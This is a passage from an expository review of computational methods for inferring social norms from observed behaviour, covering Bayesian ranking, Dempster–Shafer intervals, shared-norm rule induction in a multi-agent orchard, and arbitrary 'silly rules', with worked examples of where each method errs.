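Cranefield and colleagues tested the method on a random network of 35 places with seven norms. After each observation, the agent ranked all the candidate norms and adopted a fixed number from the top, even if some scored below "no norm". They then measured behavioural precision and recall, averaged over 50 repetitions.

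In the main comparison, the agent could see sanctions and adopted 18 norms. With 1 per cent of travellers ignoring the norms, its recall rose from 43 per cent after one observation to 86 after five and 92 after ten. Its precision barely changed, from 63 per cent after one to 64 after ten. After a few observations, the agent therefore avoided little of what was allowed, but more than a third of its own journeys still broke a real norm.

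The comparison included the sanction-mining method of Savarimuthu and colleagues and Oren and Meneguzzi's plan-recognition method. After 20 observations, the results were:

| Travellers who ignore norms | Bayesian precision / recall | Mining precision / recall | Plan recognition precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% / 96% | 45% / 5% | 0% / 0% |
| 30% | 67% / 85% | 5% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| 60% | 62% / 81% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
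| 100% | 57% / 74% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

In the last row, everyone ignores the norms, so the Bayesian method can't infer them from the routes and has to rely on sanctions.

The rival methods failed because they inferred norms that ruled out almost every legitimate journey. The test used Oren and Meneguzzi's counting version of plan recognition, which scored zero from the fifth observation onwards. The flaw in how it counts evidence against obligations may have caused it to apply dozens of false ones.

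The test also favoured the Bayesian method. The simulated travellers chose their routes using the same model that the observer used to interpret them, the norms came from the method's own language, and nearly every breach brought a sanction. Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch of languages, but argue that it matters less because they scored behaviour instead of counting rules. Their reply is fair, but it doesn't address the other two advantages. The ranking clearly beats its rivals when its assumptions hold, but the test does not show how quickly the ranking gets worse when they don't.

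The 18 adopted norms also far outnumber the seven real ones, so at least 11 were false or redundant. In an earlier version from 2015, Cranefield and colleagues had the agent adopt the top ten norms, and it reached an F1 score of up to 0.95. F1 is a kind of average of precision and recall that is high only when both are high. When violations were rare, at least 70 per cent of that agent's behaviour was compliant in groups with many norms, and up to 99 per cent in groups with few. In the 2016 experiments, the number of norms made no clear difference.

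The effect of seeing sanctions is less certain. In the 2016 results, when 30 per cent of travellers ignored the norms, seeing sanctions improved precision and reduced recall, possibly because stray punishments made the agent avoid routes that were allowed. But according to the same paper's conclusion, sanctions substantially improve recall.

### Norms between governments

Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield (2020), in *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database*, applied the same kind of ranking to news reports of how governments treat one another. They extracted 513,906 sequences of events between pairs of countries over one year, with each event coded as one of 20 types, such as consulting, threatening or providing aid. Real groups do not choose their actions by a known model, so in place of a list of plans, Murali and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each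 event from the ones before it, and used it as the "no norm" hypothesis.

Of 1,640 candidate norms, 173 ranked above "no norm". The top-ranked norm required both governments to consult each other, which they did in only 22.5 per cent of sequences. The second was narrower and required a government to consult in return when another government consulted it. Governments fulfilled each norm in the same number of sequences, 115,633, but the second norm applied to fewer than half of all sequences, so they fulfilled it about half the time when it applied.

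The broad rule could rank higher despite having many more breaches because the method estimates a separate compliance rate for each candidate, then scores the rule by how much it improves the predictions. A rule that people usually break can still outrank its rivals if it improves the predictions enough. Murali and colleagues also used an approximation that lowers the scores of conditional obligations, so the order of these two rules may not be very informative.

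To test whether the improvement was due to chance, 58 artificial data sets were generated from the statistical model alone. The winning norm did not improve the fit in any of them. This is good evidence that the statistical model misses some pattern in how governments behave, but the pattern need not be a norm. Governments may consult each other simply because they have business to discuss.

Murali and colleagues recognise the difference between normal and normative behaviour, and point out that every norm they inferred had some sanctions attached. A sanction here means that one country expressed disapproval, rejected something or reduced relations. For the winning rule, a breach had an estimated 1.1 per cent chance of bringing a sanction. This seems weak evidence that the rule is normative, because governments criticise each other for many reasons. Murali and colleagues call the work a first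 step that social scientists need to check.

### Ignorance and disagreement

A single probability does not show how much evidence it is based on. An observer who has never been in a library might give a probability of 0.5 to the claim that talking is permitted there. Another observer might give the same probability after asking twenty people, of whom ten said yes and ten said no.

Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, use Dempster–Shafer theory to distinguish ignorance from mixed evidence. The theory lets an observer assign weight to a set of answers without dividing it among them. An observer who knows nothing puts all the weight on the set "permitted or not permitted". Belief in "permitted" is the weight on that answer alone, and its plausibility is 1 minus the belief in "not permitted". These two values form an interval, which is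 [0, 1] for complete ignorance and narrows as evidence arrives. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) also uses the theory to represent mixed evidence about norms.

Each new piece of evidence moves both ends of the interval:

new belief = (1 − *w*) × old belief + *w* × belief given the new evidence

new plausibility = (1 − *w*) × old plausibility + *w* × plausibility given the new evidence

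Here *w* is the weight of the new evidence. A clear "yes" has a belief and plausibility of 1, and a clear "no" has 0 for both. Suppose *w* is 0.2 and the observer asks two people whether talking is permitted in the library:

- Before asking anyone, the interval is [0, 1].
- After a "yes", belief is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and plausibility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1, giving [0.20, 1].
- After a "no", belief is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and plausibility is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, giving [0.16, 0.80].

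A simple Bayesian observer might start with a probability of 0.5 that talking is permitted and assume that each person reports the rule correctly four times in five. A "yes" raises the probability to 0.8, and a "no" after that returns it to 0.5. A more careful observer would estimate what share of people would say that talking is permitted, treating every share as equally likely at first.

| Answers | Simple Bayesian probability | Dempster–Shafer interval | Share who would say yes, 90% Bayesian range |
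|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | [0, 1] | 0.05 to 0.95 |
| One yes, one no | 0.50 | [0.16, 0.80] | 0.14 to 0.86 |
| Ten of each, alternating | 0.50 | [0.44, 0.45] | 0.33 to 0.67 |

Both the Dempster–Shafer interval and the careful Bayesian calculation separate ignorance from conflict. The main difference is that the Bayesian calculation requires a prior, and Sarathy and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method does not. But their method requires a choice of *w*, which strongly affects the result. With *w* at 0.2, twenty answers leave an interval one percentage point wide, which is far too narrow. The interval also depends on the order of the answers, since ten yeses followed by ten noes would give [0.10, 0.11] and the reverse order [0.89, 0.90]. Reducing *w* as answers accumulate would help with both problems, and the method allows *w* to change at each step.

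Disagreement between answers can easily be confused with a lack of evidence. In a later study, *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) drove a Pepper robot around a university campus, where it asked a person up to three yes-or-no questions in each of ten places. The first "yes" about an action set its interval to [1, 1] and the first "no" set it to [0, 0], so a single answer removed all ignorance from the interval. Some intervals later became wider, such as [0, 0.5] for talking quietly in the library, presumably because a second answer contradicted the first. A wide interval would therefore indicate disagreement in this study, but a lack of evidence in the original method.

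### The library and the boardroom

Sarathy and colleagues represent each norm with a context, an action and an interval, and mark it as an obligation, a prohibition or a permission. The observer can then hold that talking is permitted in a boardroom without concluding anything about libraries. The researchers' surveys suggest that people's norms are also specific to context. For *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017) collected the seven actions that people most often listed as permitted in each of eight scenes. Only five of these 56 actions came up for more than one scene.

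To test the learning method, they simulated two agents moving from a library into a boardroom. Agent 1 always knew which room it was in, while Agent 2 was unsure near the doorway. The evidence came from people who had looked at pictures of the rooms and said whether each action was permitted:

| Action and place | People who said it was permitted | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking, library | 42% | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
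| Talking, boardroom | 100% | [0.62, 1.00] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Walking, library | 91% | [0.57, 0.94] | [0.45, 0.67] |
| Walking, boardroom | 32% | [0.21, 0.57] | [0.33, 0.55] |

Agent 1's intervals all contain the true share. Agent 2's are narrower, but all four miss it, the last by only one percentage point. Agent 2 counted what it saw near the doorway as evidence about both rooms, so it had more evidence for each norm, but some of that evidence came from the wrong place. An agent that treated narrower intervals as more reliable would trust the worse results.

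A Bayesian observer that is unsure of its context can average over the places it might be in. Suppose that somebody in the library talks with probability 0.1 if talking is banned there and 0.5 if it isn't, and that somebody in the boardroom talks with probability 0.9 either way. If the observer knows it is in the library, hearing talk multiplies the odds on the ban by 0.2. If it thinks the two rooms are equally likely, the evidence against the ban is weaker, and the factor is (0.05 + 0.45) / (0.25 + 0.45) = 0.71.

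More importantly, the two approaches treat behaviour differently. Sarathy and colleagues count a person who is quiet in the library as endorsing the norm of being quiet. But someone reading alone would be quiet even without a norm, and the Bayesian comparison with "no norm" allows for this. Sarathy and colleagues' test avoided this problem because it used people's stated opinions about what is permitted. It therefore shows that their method can summarise opinions by context, but not whether it could learn the same norms by watching people.

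### When the top candidate is wrong

Suppose one walker in five is a senior member, who may cross the lawn, and the visitor's list contains only "no walking on this lawn" and "no norm". For every five walkers, he sees on average four detours and one crossing. The four detours multiply the odds in favour of the ban by about 5,500 and the crossing divides them by about 400, so the odds grow roughly 14-fold with every five walkers. The longer he watches, the surer he becomes of a ban without exceptions, even though that rule gives crossing a probability of only 0.002 and one walker in five crosses.

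The visitor could detect this mistake from the surprise, but never from the odds. Each crossing has a surprise of 6.1 under the ban, which should not happen so often if the rule is true, so the visitor should look for new candidates. The 2016 method, like the one used for governments, evaluates only one norm at a time, which can cause errors when a group has several.

The observer's assumption about how often people break norms can also decide the result. In the two-journey example, raising the assumed rate from 1 to 30 per cent moved the odds from 0.98 to 25. Murali and colleagues avoid guessing the rate by estimating it from the data. But if each rule can be given whatever compliance rate fits the data best, the observer may mistake a weak regularity for a norm that people often break.

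Finally, the observer has to decide how high a score must be before it accepts a norm. In the earlier example of the ban on *b*, with 1 per cent of travellers ignoring norms, two peaceful journeys through *c* lift the ban's odds above 1, and eight lift them above 100. Without any norm, two travellers in a row would both choose *c* one time in four, and eight in a row would do so one time in 256. If an observer had 1,932 candidates that were all this easy to satisfy by luck, about 480 false norms would pass a threshold of 1, and seven or eight would pass a threshold of 100.

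With the higher threshold, the observer takes longer to detect a real norm, because it needs eight relevant journeys. If only one journey in fifty involves the choice between *b* and *c*, that takes about 400 journeys. Cranefield and colleagues point out that the prior, which is the same for all their candidates, doesn't affect the candidates' order but does affect which ones rank above "no norm".

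No single threshold suits every norm, because some mistakes are worse than others. In the lawn example, if the visitor's belief in the norm is *p*, crossing has an expected loss of 5 + 10*p* and going round has a loss of 9, so he should go round once *p* is above 0.4. Two walkers are enough to raise his belief to 0.43, so he should go round even though he still thinks there is probably no norm. If the penalty for breaking the norm were 40 instead of 10, he should go round once *p* is above 0.1.

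## Inferring a whole set of norms assumed to be shared

A college has many rules at once, so a visitor needs to know which set is in force. The ranking methods described so far score each candidate norm separately against "no norm". They can rank "no walking on any grass" and "no walking on this lawn" first and second without showing whether the college has one of these rules, both or neither.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built an agent that tries to infer a small community's whole set of norms by watching its members. The agent assumes that every member knows the same norms and mostly obeys them. A later experiment left out the experienced members and had the learning agents watch one another. The agents came to agree on norms that nobody had given them.

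### An orchard with five norms

The community lives in a grid world adapted from Melting Pot, DeepMind's collection of multi-agent test environments. Agents gain a reward of 1 for each apple they eat and lose 0.01 for each action. Apples grow back faster near other apples and more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Each agent has a marked territory, which the others can physically enter, and an appearance that shows its role as a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

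A Markov game is a Markov decision process with several agents, each with its own reward, whose combined actions determine what happens next. A norm-augmented Markov game adds beliefs about which norms the others follow, and a cost for breaking a norm that one believes in. Each agent then tries to maximise

augmented reward = ordinary reward − Σ (belief in norm × cost of breaking it)

where the sum runs over the norms that its action would break. The visitor to the college was in effect doing this calculation when he went round the lawn without being sure that there was a rule.

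The norms come in two formats:

- A prohibition names an action and an outcome that the action must not produce. For example, an agent must not move to a square that holds apples and lies in someone else's territory.
- An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, a cleaner who finds the river more than 30 per cent dirty must clean it within 20 steps.

An agent normally collects apples while avoiding forbidden moves. When something triggers an obligation, the agent stops collecting and plans how to reach the obligation's goal. Permissions have no separate format, so an exception has to be part of the rule, as when an obligation applies only to cleaners.

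The experienced agents follow two prohibitions and three obligations, including the two examples above and an obligation for farmers to pay their cleaners in apples.

### Assuming that everyone knows the norms

The learner assumes that the other agents plan their actions to comply with the norms, and that they are certain what the norms are. Without the second assumption, it would have to work out what each agent believes. For example, a farmer who fails to pay may never have heard of the duty, or may think that the cleaner has not heard of it. Even if the learner ignored beliefs about other agents' beliefs, allowing each of three agents to hold a different set of norms would cube the number of possibilities.

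Assuming that norms are shared also lets the learner pool evidence from different agents, as Tan and Ong proposed that people do. Several strangers going around the lawn are therefore stronger evidence of a norm than one person doing it repeatedly.

The assumption that norms are shared is false if a group contains factions with different rules or if people follow standards of their own. Writing roles into the norms solves the problem of factions only if the learner can see who has which role and the candidate norms include the right distinction. Alcaraz's research questions for the field include how to detect sub-communities and how to tell an individual's norms from a society's. The assumption is true by design in the debating community that Wynn and colleagues built, because every established member follows the same norm.

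The assumption also fails if the people being watched are newcomers. A visitor may walk around the lawn only because he thinks there might be a rule, and someone watching him will assume he knows there is one. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge that other agents may be uncertain too, but keep the assumption because it makes learning much simpler.

### Too many sets to score

Their list contains 31 prohibitions and 37 obligations. Since each of the 68 norms may or may not be in force, there are 2⁶⁸ possible sets, or about 3 × 10²⁰. A computer scoring a billion sets a second would take more than 9,000 years to update their probabilities after a single observation.

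Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan therefore use a mean-field approximation, which treats the probability of a set as the product of separate probabilities for each norm. The learner can then update each norm separately:

new belief in norm ∝ old belief in norm × P(action | this is the only norm)

The Boltzmann rule supplies the last term, using values from the planning program. Each observation now takes 68 small updates.

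However, the approximation prevents "explaining away", in which accepting one explanation makes another less necessary. Suppose the visitor to the college starts with a belief of 0.05 in each of two norms, one against walking on any grass and one against walking on this lawn. He then sees three different people go round this lawn. Under the earlier assumptions, the detours are about 640 times as likely if at least one of the norms holds as if neither does.

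| | Any grass | This lawn | At least one | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the detours | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.003 |
| After, scoring all four sets | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| After, mean-field | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.999 | 0.94 |

The exact calculation shows that a norm is almost certainly in force, but the visitor can't tell which one. The mean-field calculation counts the same detours as full evidence for each norm. A visitor who relied on it and accepted any norm with a probability of at least 0.95 would accept both, although there is only a 3 per cent chance that both are in force.

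### What the learner found

In the first experiment, a learner watched three experienced agents, one in each role, for 300 steps. It started with a belief of 0.05 in every candidate and accepted those that reached 0.95. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan ran each condition 13 times, here and in the other experiments. With all five norms active, the average results were:

| Steps | Precision | Recall | Norms accepted | False norms |
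|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 3 | 1 |
| 150 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 7 | 4 |
| 225 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 12 | 8 |
| 300 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 13 | 9 |

The last two columns are rough calculations from the averages. A recall of 0.83 means the learner found about 4.2 of the five norms, and a precision of 0.32 means those norms made up about a third of what it accepted. In the last 75 steps, it gained on average about one false norm and only 0.2 of a real one.

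With one active norm, precision was only 0.06. The same calculation gives about nine false norms in that case, and between nine and twelve for every number of active norms from one to five. The learner therefore seems to accept roughly ten false norms however many the group has. A community with no norms would be the best test of this, but the paper reports only that precision and recall were both zero in that case, and precision would be zero however many false norms the learner accepted.

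Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan inspected the runs and found two main sources of false norms. One was what they call accidentally fulfilled prohibitions. The learner sometimes concluded that agents must not move when the river is more than 55 per cent dirty, though the river rarely got that dirty because agents kept cleaning it. It is not clear why the learner inferred a rule about such a rare situation, but one possible reason is that the planner looks ahead. If dirt would stop everyone from moving, agents would have an extra reason to clean the river, so ordinary cleaning would make the ban look more likely.

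The other source was logical overlap between rules. The list includes a rule that cleaners must clean the river when it is more than 30 per cent dirty, and six more versions with thresholds from 35 to 60 per cent. A cleaner who follows the first rule will normally satisfy the other six, and the mean-field approximation lets the same behaviour count as evidence for every version.

Some of these mistakes matter more than others. An agent loses nothing by accepting a rule that a real one already implies, but a false ban on moving could do a lot of harm. In this world, breaking a prohibition brings a penalty of 1 and fulfilling an obligation brings a reward of 1, so a cleaner that believed in the ban and stood several steps from the river would do better to stay where it was while the river got dirtier. The paper counts rules, so its precision of 0.32 does not show how much the false norms restricted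 the learner. The behavioural measures used by Cranefield and colleagues would have been more informative.

The learner also missed a real norm. After 300 steps, its average belief in the farmer's duty to pay was only 0.4. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay, and the learner often inferred that there was no rule when paying was merely difficult. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a better learner would recognise unintentional failures. In principle the chase is evidence of the duty, since a farmer with no duty to pay would have little reason to run after a cleaner.

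They contrast the 300 steps with the millions needed by model-free methods, which learn habits by trial and error. The learner is fast, but it was helped a great deal by starting with a working model of the orchard and a short list of candidate norms that included all five real ones. It also did much more computation per step.

The second experiment tested whether the norms made the community better off. With all five active, the agents' combined reward rose steadily and few orchards dried up. Without them, orchards dried up quickly. The duty to clean the river made the most difference, while the bans on picking apples where few were growing had little effect, perhaps because saving apples also meant eating fewer. The norms were useful, but the experiment is weak evidence of how well the learner inferred them, because three of the four agents already had them.

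### Acting on uncertain norms

An agent that is uncertain about a norm still has to decide whether to obey it. Weighing every possible set of norms by its probability would again be too slow, so Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tried two simpler policies.

With thresholding, the agent obeys every norm whose probability is above a fixed level, here 0.95, and ignores the rest. Its behaviour is steady and predictable. They suggest that this suits cases where breaking a norm has serious consequences, but 0.95 seems too high for this, since the agent would ignore a norm with a probability of 0.9, however serious the breach.

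With sampling, the agent draws a set of norms at random according to its beliefs, obeys that set for a few steps, and then draws again. If its belief in the farmer's duty to pay is 0.4, the duty appears in 40 per cent of its draws. Sampling lets an agent try out norms it is unsure of, which can help it explore.

It also makes agents obey norms for which they have no evidence. A newcomer with a belief of 0.05 in each of 68 norms will obey an average of 3.4 of them in each draw, and at least one in 97 per cent of draws. This does little harm if everyone else knows the rules, but it matters much more in a group with many newcomers.

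### Passing norms on

The third experiment tested whether norms would survive as members died. Six agents, two in each role, lived for a fixed number of steps. When one died, a "child" with the same role took its place, starting with a belief of 0.05 in every norm. Three experienced agents were present at the start, and all the agents used sampling.

The prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Obligations did not reliably survive even when agents lived for 600 steps, although the learner in the first experiment had learned most of them within 300. The population eventually forgot all the obligations.

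Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest two reasons. The first is that an agent could learn a general prohibition from five others, but the duties of its own role from only one. The second is that sampling interfered with long tasks, because the agents redrew their norms every 10 steps and gave up on an obligation if it was missing from the new draw. If an agent's belief in an obligation is 0.8 and the obligation takes 30 steps to fulfil, it has to appear in three draws in a row, which happens only 51 per cent of the time. With the same belief in a prohibition, the agent would obey it in 80 per cent of its draws. Each abandoned task also gives the others less evidence that the duty exists, so they become less likely to perform it.

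The experiment does not show which reason mattered more. Running it again with thresholding would help, since agents would then finish what they started.

People also lose complicated norms, but they can repair them. In *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms*, Yu and Thompson (2026) studied 674 pairs of people choosing spaces in a virtual car park. Partners paid a heavy cost if they chose the same space and got a discount if they chose different spaces of the same colour. Prices, colours and available spaces changed from round to round.

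Each person first learned one of three procedures that earlier pairs had worked out. In one of them, the partners take turns to have the cheapest space that qualifies for the discount. To make sure people had learned their procedure, Yu and Thompson had them predict the choices of the pair it came from. Some pairs had learned the same procedure and others different ones, and half of each kind could chat midway through the task. The table shows the share of pairs that kept a procedure they had been taught:

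| | Chat midway | No chat |
|---|---|---|
| Both learned the same procedure | 59% | 24% |
| Each learned a different one | 52% | 11% |

The assumption of shared norms was true for the pairs in the top row, but only about a quarter of them kept the procedure when they could not talk. Among pairs with different procedures and no chat, those who did well often used a simpler rule, such as one partner always taking the cheaper space. Turn-taking was especially likely to disappear in this group. Like the cleaner's duty, it requires people to keep track of something over time. But these procedures are closer to conventions than to obligations, since nobody had a duty to follow them.

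The orchard agents can't talk, so they have no equivalent of the midway chat. A cleaner unsure of its duty could learn about it only by watching the other cleaner, which might be equally unsure.

### Norms that nobody started with

In the last experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three learners together, one in each role, with no experienced agents. There were no existing norms, but each learner assumed that the others knew some. Each learner sampled its norms and redrew them every 15 steps.

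To see whether the learners were coming to agree, the researchers tracked two averages of their beliefs in the norms that did best. The arithmetic mean rises if even one learner becomes convinced. The geometric mean, found by multiplying the three beliefs and taking the cube root, stays low until all three learners are convinced. If one learner's belief is 0.95 and the other two's are 0.05, the arithmetic mean is 0.35 and the geometric mean is 0.13. In the experiment, the arithmetic mean rose gradually and the geometric mean rose sharply later, so one or two learners became convinced first and the others followed.

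The norms that emerged most often included:

| Norm | Runs in which it emerged |
|---|---|
| Do not move if the river is more than 55% dirty | 8 of 13 |
| Do not move if the river is more than 60% dirty | 8 of 13 |
| Egalitarians must clean the river if it is more than 30% dirty | 8 of 13 |
| Do not move while facing east | 6 of 13 |
| Do not take an apple that has no others around it | 5 of 13 |
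| Do not enter other agents' property | 4 of 13 |

The paper prints these shares as "0.61%" and so on, but they match fractions of 13 runs, so the percentage sign must be a mistake.

Some of these norms are useful, such as the duty to clean the river, but others, such as a ban on moving while facing east, help nobody. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan attribute the useless norms to the built-in penalty for breaking a norm, which makes agents obey a rule whether or not it does any good. They expect that agents would end up with better norms if they chose more strategically which ones to follow.

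The way the agents learn may also favour pointless rules. An agent that happens to draw the ban on facing east will stand still after turning that way, even with apples in reach. The other agents can't explain this by its own interests, so they treat it as evidence of a norm. A sensible rule that agents would often follow anyway produces less surprising behaviour, so it spreads less easily.

The ban on moving when the river is dirty could sustain itself in another way. If agents who believe in it stop moving, they may also stop cleaning. The river would then stay dirty, and the agents would keep seeing one another stand still.

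### When a false norm becomes real

The same thing could happen at the college. Suppose there is no rule about the lawn, but the first two walkers go round it, mostly because some people dislike grass. Under the earlier assumptions, this happens about once in 75 times. A visitor who sees them goes round as a precaution, because his belief that there is a norm is 0.43. The next visitor sees that three people have gone round and assumes they all know the rules, so his belief is 0.87. The belief of the visitor after that is 0.98.

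All the evidence comes from the first two walkers. The first visitor would have gone round after seeing them whether or not there was a rule, so his detour should have left belief in the rule at 0.43. But the visitors assume that everybody they watch knows the norms, so they count each copied detour as new evidence. After five people have gone round, seeing somebody walk straight across would lower belief only to 0.55, and the next visitor would still go round.

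Up to this point the visitors are wrong. A belief that the lawn was waterlogged would stay wrong however many of them held it, because the ground would still be dry. But a norm consists partly of what people believe and expect. Once the regular visitors all go round the lawn, expect others to do the same and disapprove of anyone who doesn't, they meet Bicchieri's conditions for following a norm. A newcomer who infers a norm among the visitors is then right, even though the college authorities still have no rule.

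In the theory of norm-augmented Markov games, a set of norms can be stable without being useful or having been in force when the agents first inferred it. A situation is a normative equilibrium if no agent gains by changing its behaviour, all agents share the same beliefs about the norms, and they expect to comply with those norms nearly all the time. The set is stable if the agents believe in the norms strongly enough and lose enough by breaking them.

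Some evidence suggests that a similar change can happen among people, though through what they say rather than what they do. Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025), in *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, told participants about imaginary creatures called Glerks, for whom some action was dangerous. In one version, purple berries were poisonous. Participants wrote down what they would tell a Glerk child about the island, and the next group learned about the island only from one of those messages. This continued for four generations, with 90 people per generation for each of five dangers.

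The messages increasingly left out the reason, so that "don't eat the purple berries because they are poisonous" became "don't eat the purple berries". On a scale from 1 to 6, average agreement that the action was forbidden rose from 3.48 among people who had read the original text to 4.32 in the fourth generation. Agreement that Glerks are punished for it rose from 3.21 to 3.82. These changes are modest, and no real group changed its behaviour, but the results show how a warning about wet grass could turn into a belief that the college forbids walking on it.

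Most theories give sanctions a larger role in sustaining norms. Wynn and colleagues say that group enforcement can stabilise almost any arbitrary rule. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers learn norms by seeing sanctions, and that each sanction makes further sanctions more likely. The orchard agents never punish one another, so their norms depend on a built-in wish to comply. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan defend this because designers can often build machines that want to follow norms. That makes the machines easier to live with, but it also removes a possible check, because an agent without that wish would keep moving while facing east, and the others would see it do so.

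### Reducing the errors

Overlapping rules look like the easiest problem to fix. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan propose narrowing down the individual norms, then comparing sets of those that remain. With 13 norms left, the learner would have only 8,192 sets to score. It would have to keep its original observations, though, because it has already counted the same evidence several times in forming its mean-field beliefs.

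Comparing sets of norms would not remove prohibitions that are fulfilled by accident. *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (Li, Petruchik and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to medical protocols, where the researchers considered it too risky for agents to learn "silly" norms. They let agents try out norms in a simulated medical setting and made changes in belief more gradual. The agents learned both of the real protocols on a list that also contained 30 control norms, and did not come to believe strongly in any invalid norm. Trying out a protocol makes sense in medicine because a good protocol should help patients. It would be less useful at the college, where a real rule about the lawn may have no benefit to detect, and a test of usefulness would then reject it along with the false rules.

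Neither change deals with learners who mistake one another for experts. A newcomer could give more weight to long-standing members of the group, or ask people how they know the rule. By asking, the visitors to the college would soon discover that they had all learned the rule by watching each other.

Researchers face a similar difficulty with language-model agents. In the orchard, they can read each agent's belief in a norm as a number, so they can tell whether agents that behave alike also share a norm. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) studies how norms emerge when language models play a game about contributing to a common fund. There, researchers have to ask the agents what they expect of one another, and the paper cautions that the answers are not direct evidence of what the models represent internally.

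## Spurious norms: mistaking habits for rules

The visitors who copied one another round the lawn created a norm where none had existed. A newcomer can also join a group that does have a norm and mistake some of its habits for part of that norm. Suppose nearly everyone who comes through the college gate pats a stone lion and then walks round the lawn. The college forbids walking on the grass and nobody minds whether visitors pat the lion, but a visitor who has only seen people do both can't tell which is required.

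The attribution problem arises when several behaviours occur together but the group enforces only one of them, and the observer has to work out which. An observer who picks the wrong one, or all of them, has inferred a spurious norm, a rule that the group does not hold.

### Which observations help

The table shows what the visitor might see, and whether it fits each of three possibilities.

| Observation | Lawn rule only | Lion rule only | Both rules |
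|---|---|---|---|
| Pats the lion, goes round, nobody objects | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Ignores the lion, crosses the grass, porter shouts | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Ignores the lion, goes round, nobody objects | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| Ignores the lion, goes round, porter shouts | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| Pats the lion, crosses the grass, nobody objects | Does not fit | Fits | Does not fit |
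| Pats the lion, crosses the grass, porter shouts | Fits | Does not fit | Fits |

The first row covers people who do everything the group does. Observing a thousand of them would not help distinguish the three possibilities. The shout in the second row shows that some rule exists, but not which one, because the offender departed from both behaviours at once. The remaining rows help because somebody does one thing without the other. The most useful case is the walker who ignores the lion, goes round the grass and is not shouted at, since that leaves only the lawn rule without anyone having to break it.

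The table assumes that the porter sees everything. If he misses most breaches, his silence is weak evidence, and the visitor would need to see many people ignore the lion.

Effort is another clue that a behaviour follows a norm. Walking round a lawn instead of across it takes extra time, so people probably have a reason for it, whereas they do many easy things, such as patting a lion statue, for no particular reason. But effort is a weak guide, because many real norms, such as saying good morning, take almost no effort to follow.

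### Pointless rules that groups really enforce

Discarding behaviour because it seems to have no purpose would be a mistake, as Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) explain in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*. They call arbitrary norms "silly rules", meaning norms whose observance brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, and give a dress code as an example.

Ethnographers who studied the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, found that the men spend four hours or more a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill and keep the finished arrows warm. On nine foraging trips in one season they carried 402 arrows but used only nine, because they shot most of the game with a shotgun. A machine that learned arrow-making by inverse reinforcement learning might keep the steps that help an arrow fly and drop the others, and so break Awá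 norms. The best evidence that these are norms is how the village treats the one man who makes his arrows differently. His are 2.3 metres long, while other men's are at most 1.7, and he uses bright feathers. The others mock him, and he does not socialise with them.

The mockery is good evidence that he has broken some norm, but it doesn't show which one, because he departs from custom in at least two ways, like the walker who ignored the lion and crossed the grass. His case also doesn't show how the Awá would treat a man who left his feathers unsmoked.

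Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 agents to explain why groups might keep arbitrary norms. Each agent knows the rules but is unsure what share of the others would punish a breach, and it benefits from membership only if more than half would. When two agents meet, a rule chosen at random applies, and each agent shows whether it is willing to punish. Under an important rule, the potential victim gains 1 if the other agent would punish and loses 1 if it would not. Under an arbitrary rule, neither agent gains or loses anything, but each still learns whether the other would punish.

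An arbitrary norm lets members check at little risk whether their group enforces its rules. Suppose an agent's beliefs are equivalent to having met 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers, so it puts the share of punishers at 0.6. If the next agent it meets is a non-punisher, its estimate falls to 1.2/3 = 0.4, and it would expect to lose by staying in the group. If nine meetings in ten concern arbitrary norms, the agent can observe several more members before it risks much.

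In one test, 60 per cent of agents would punish violations, but group members had become unsure of this. When nine in ten meetings concerned arbitrary norms, about 75 per cent of groups survived for 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer arbitrary norms lost most of their members before they stabilised. When only 40 per cent of agents would punish violations, members were better off leaving, and groups with many arbitrary norms broke up sooner. But when members were already confident about enforcement, arbitrary norms only made them worse off, and if the loss was large enough, the groups with the most arbitrary norms collapsed.

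These results depend on the assumption that the same agents punish every kind of breach. If people who police a dress code were no more likely than others to police theft, watching them enforce the dress code would not help members predict whether theft will be punished.

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) tests a related idea with reinforcement learning. Its agents gather 24 kinds of berry, each worth 4 points. One kind is poisonous, but the poison takes effect only after 100 time steps and then reduces every later berry to 1 point, which makes it hard for agents to learn which berry was to blame. Agents can fire a beam that takes 35 points from its target and 20 from the user. In some populations the poisonous berry is taboo. An agent that eats it appears to the others in a different colour, and whoever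 then hits the offender gains a net 15 points. Other populations also have a taboo on a harmless berry, and a third set has no taboos.

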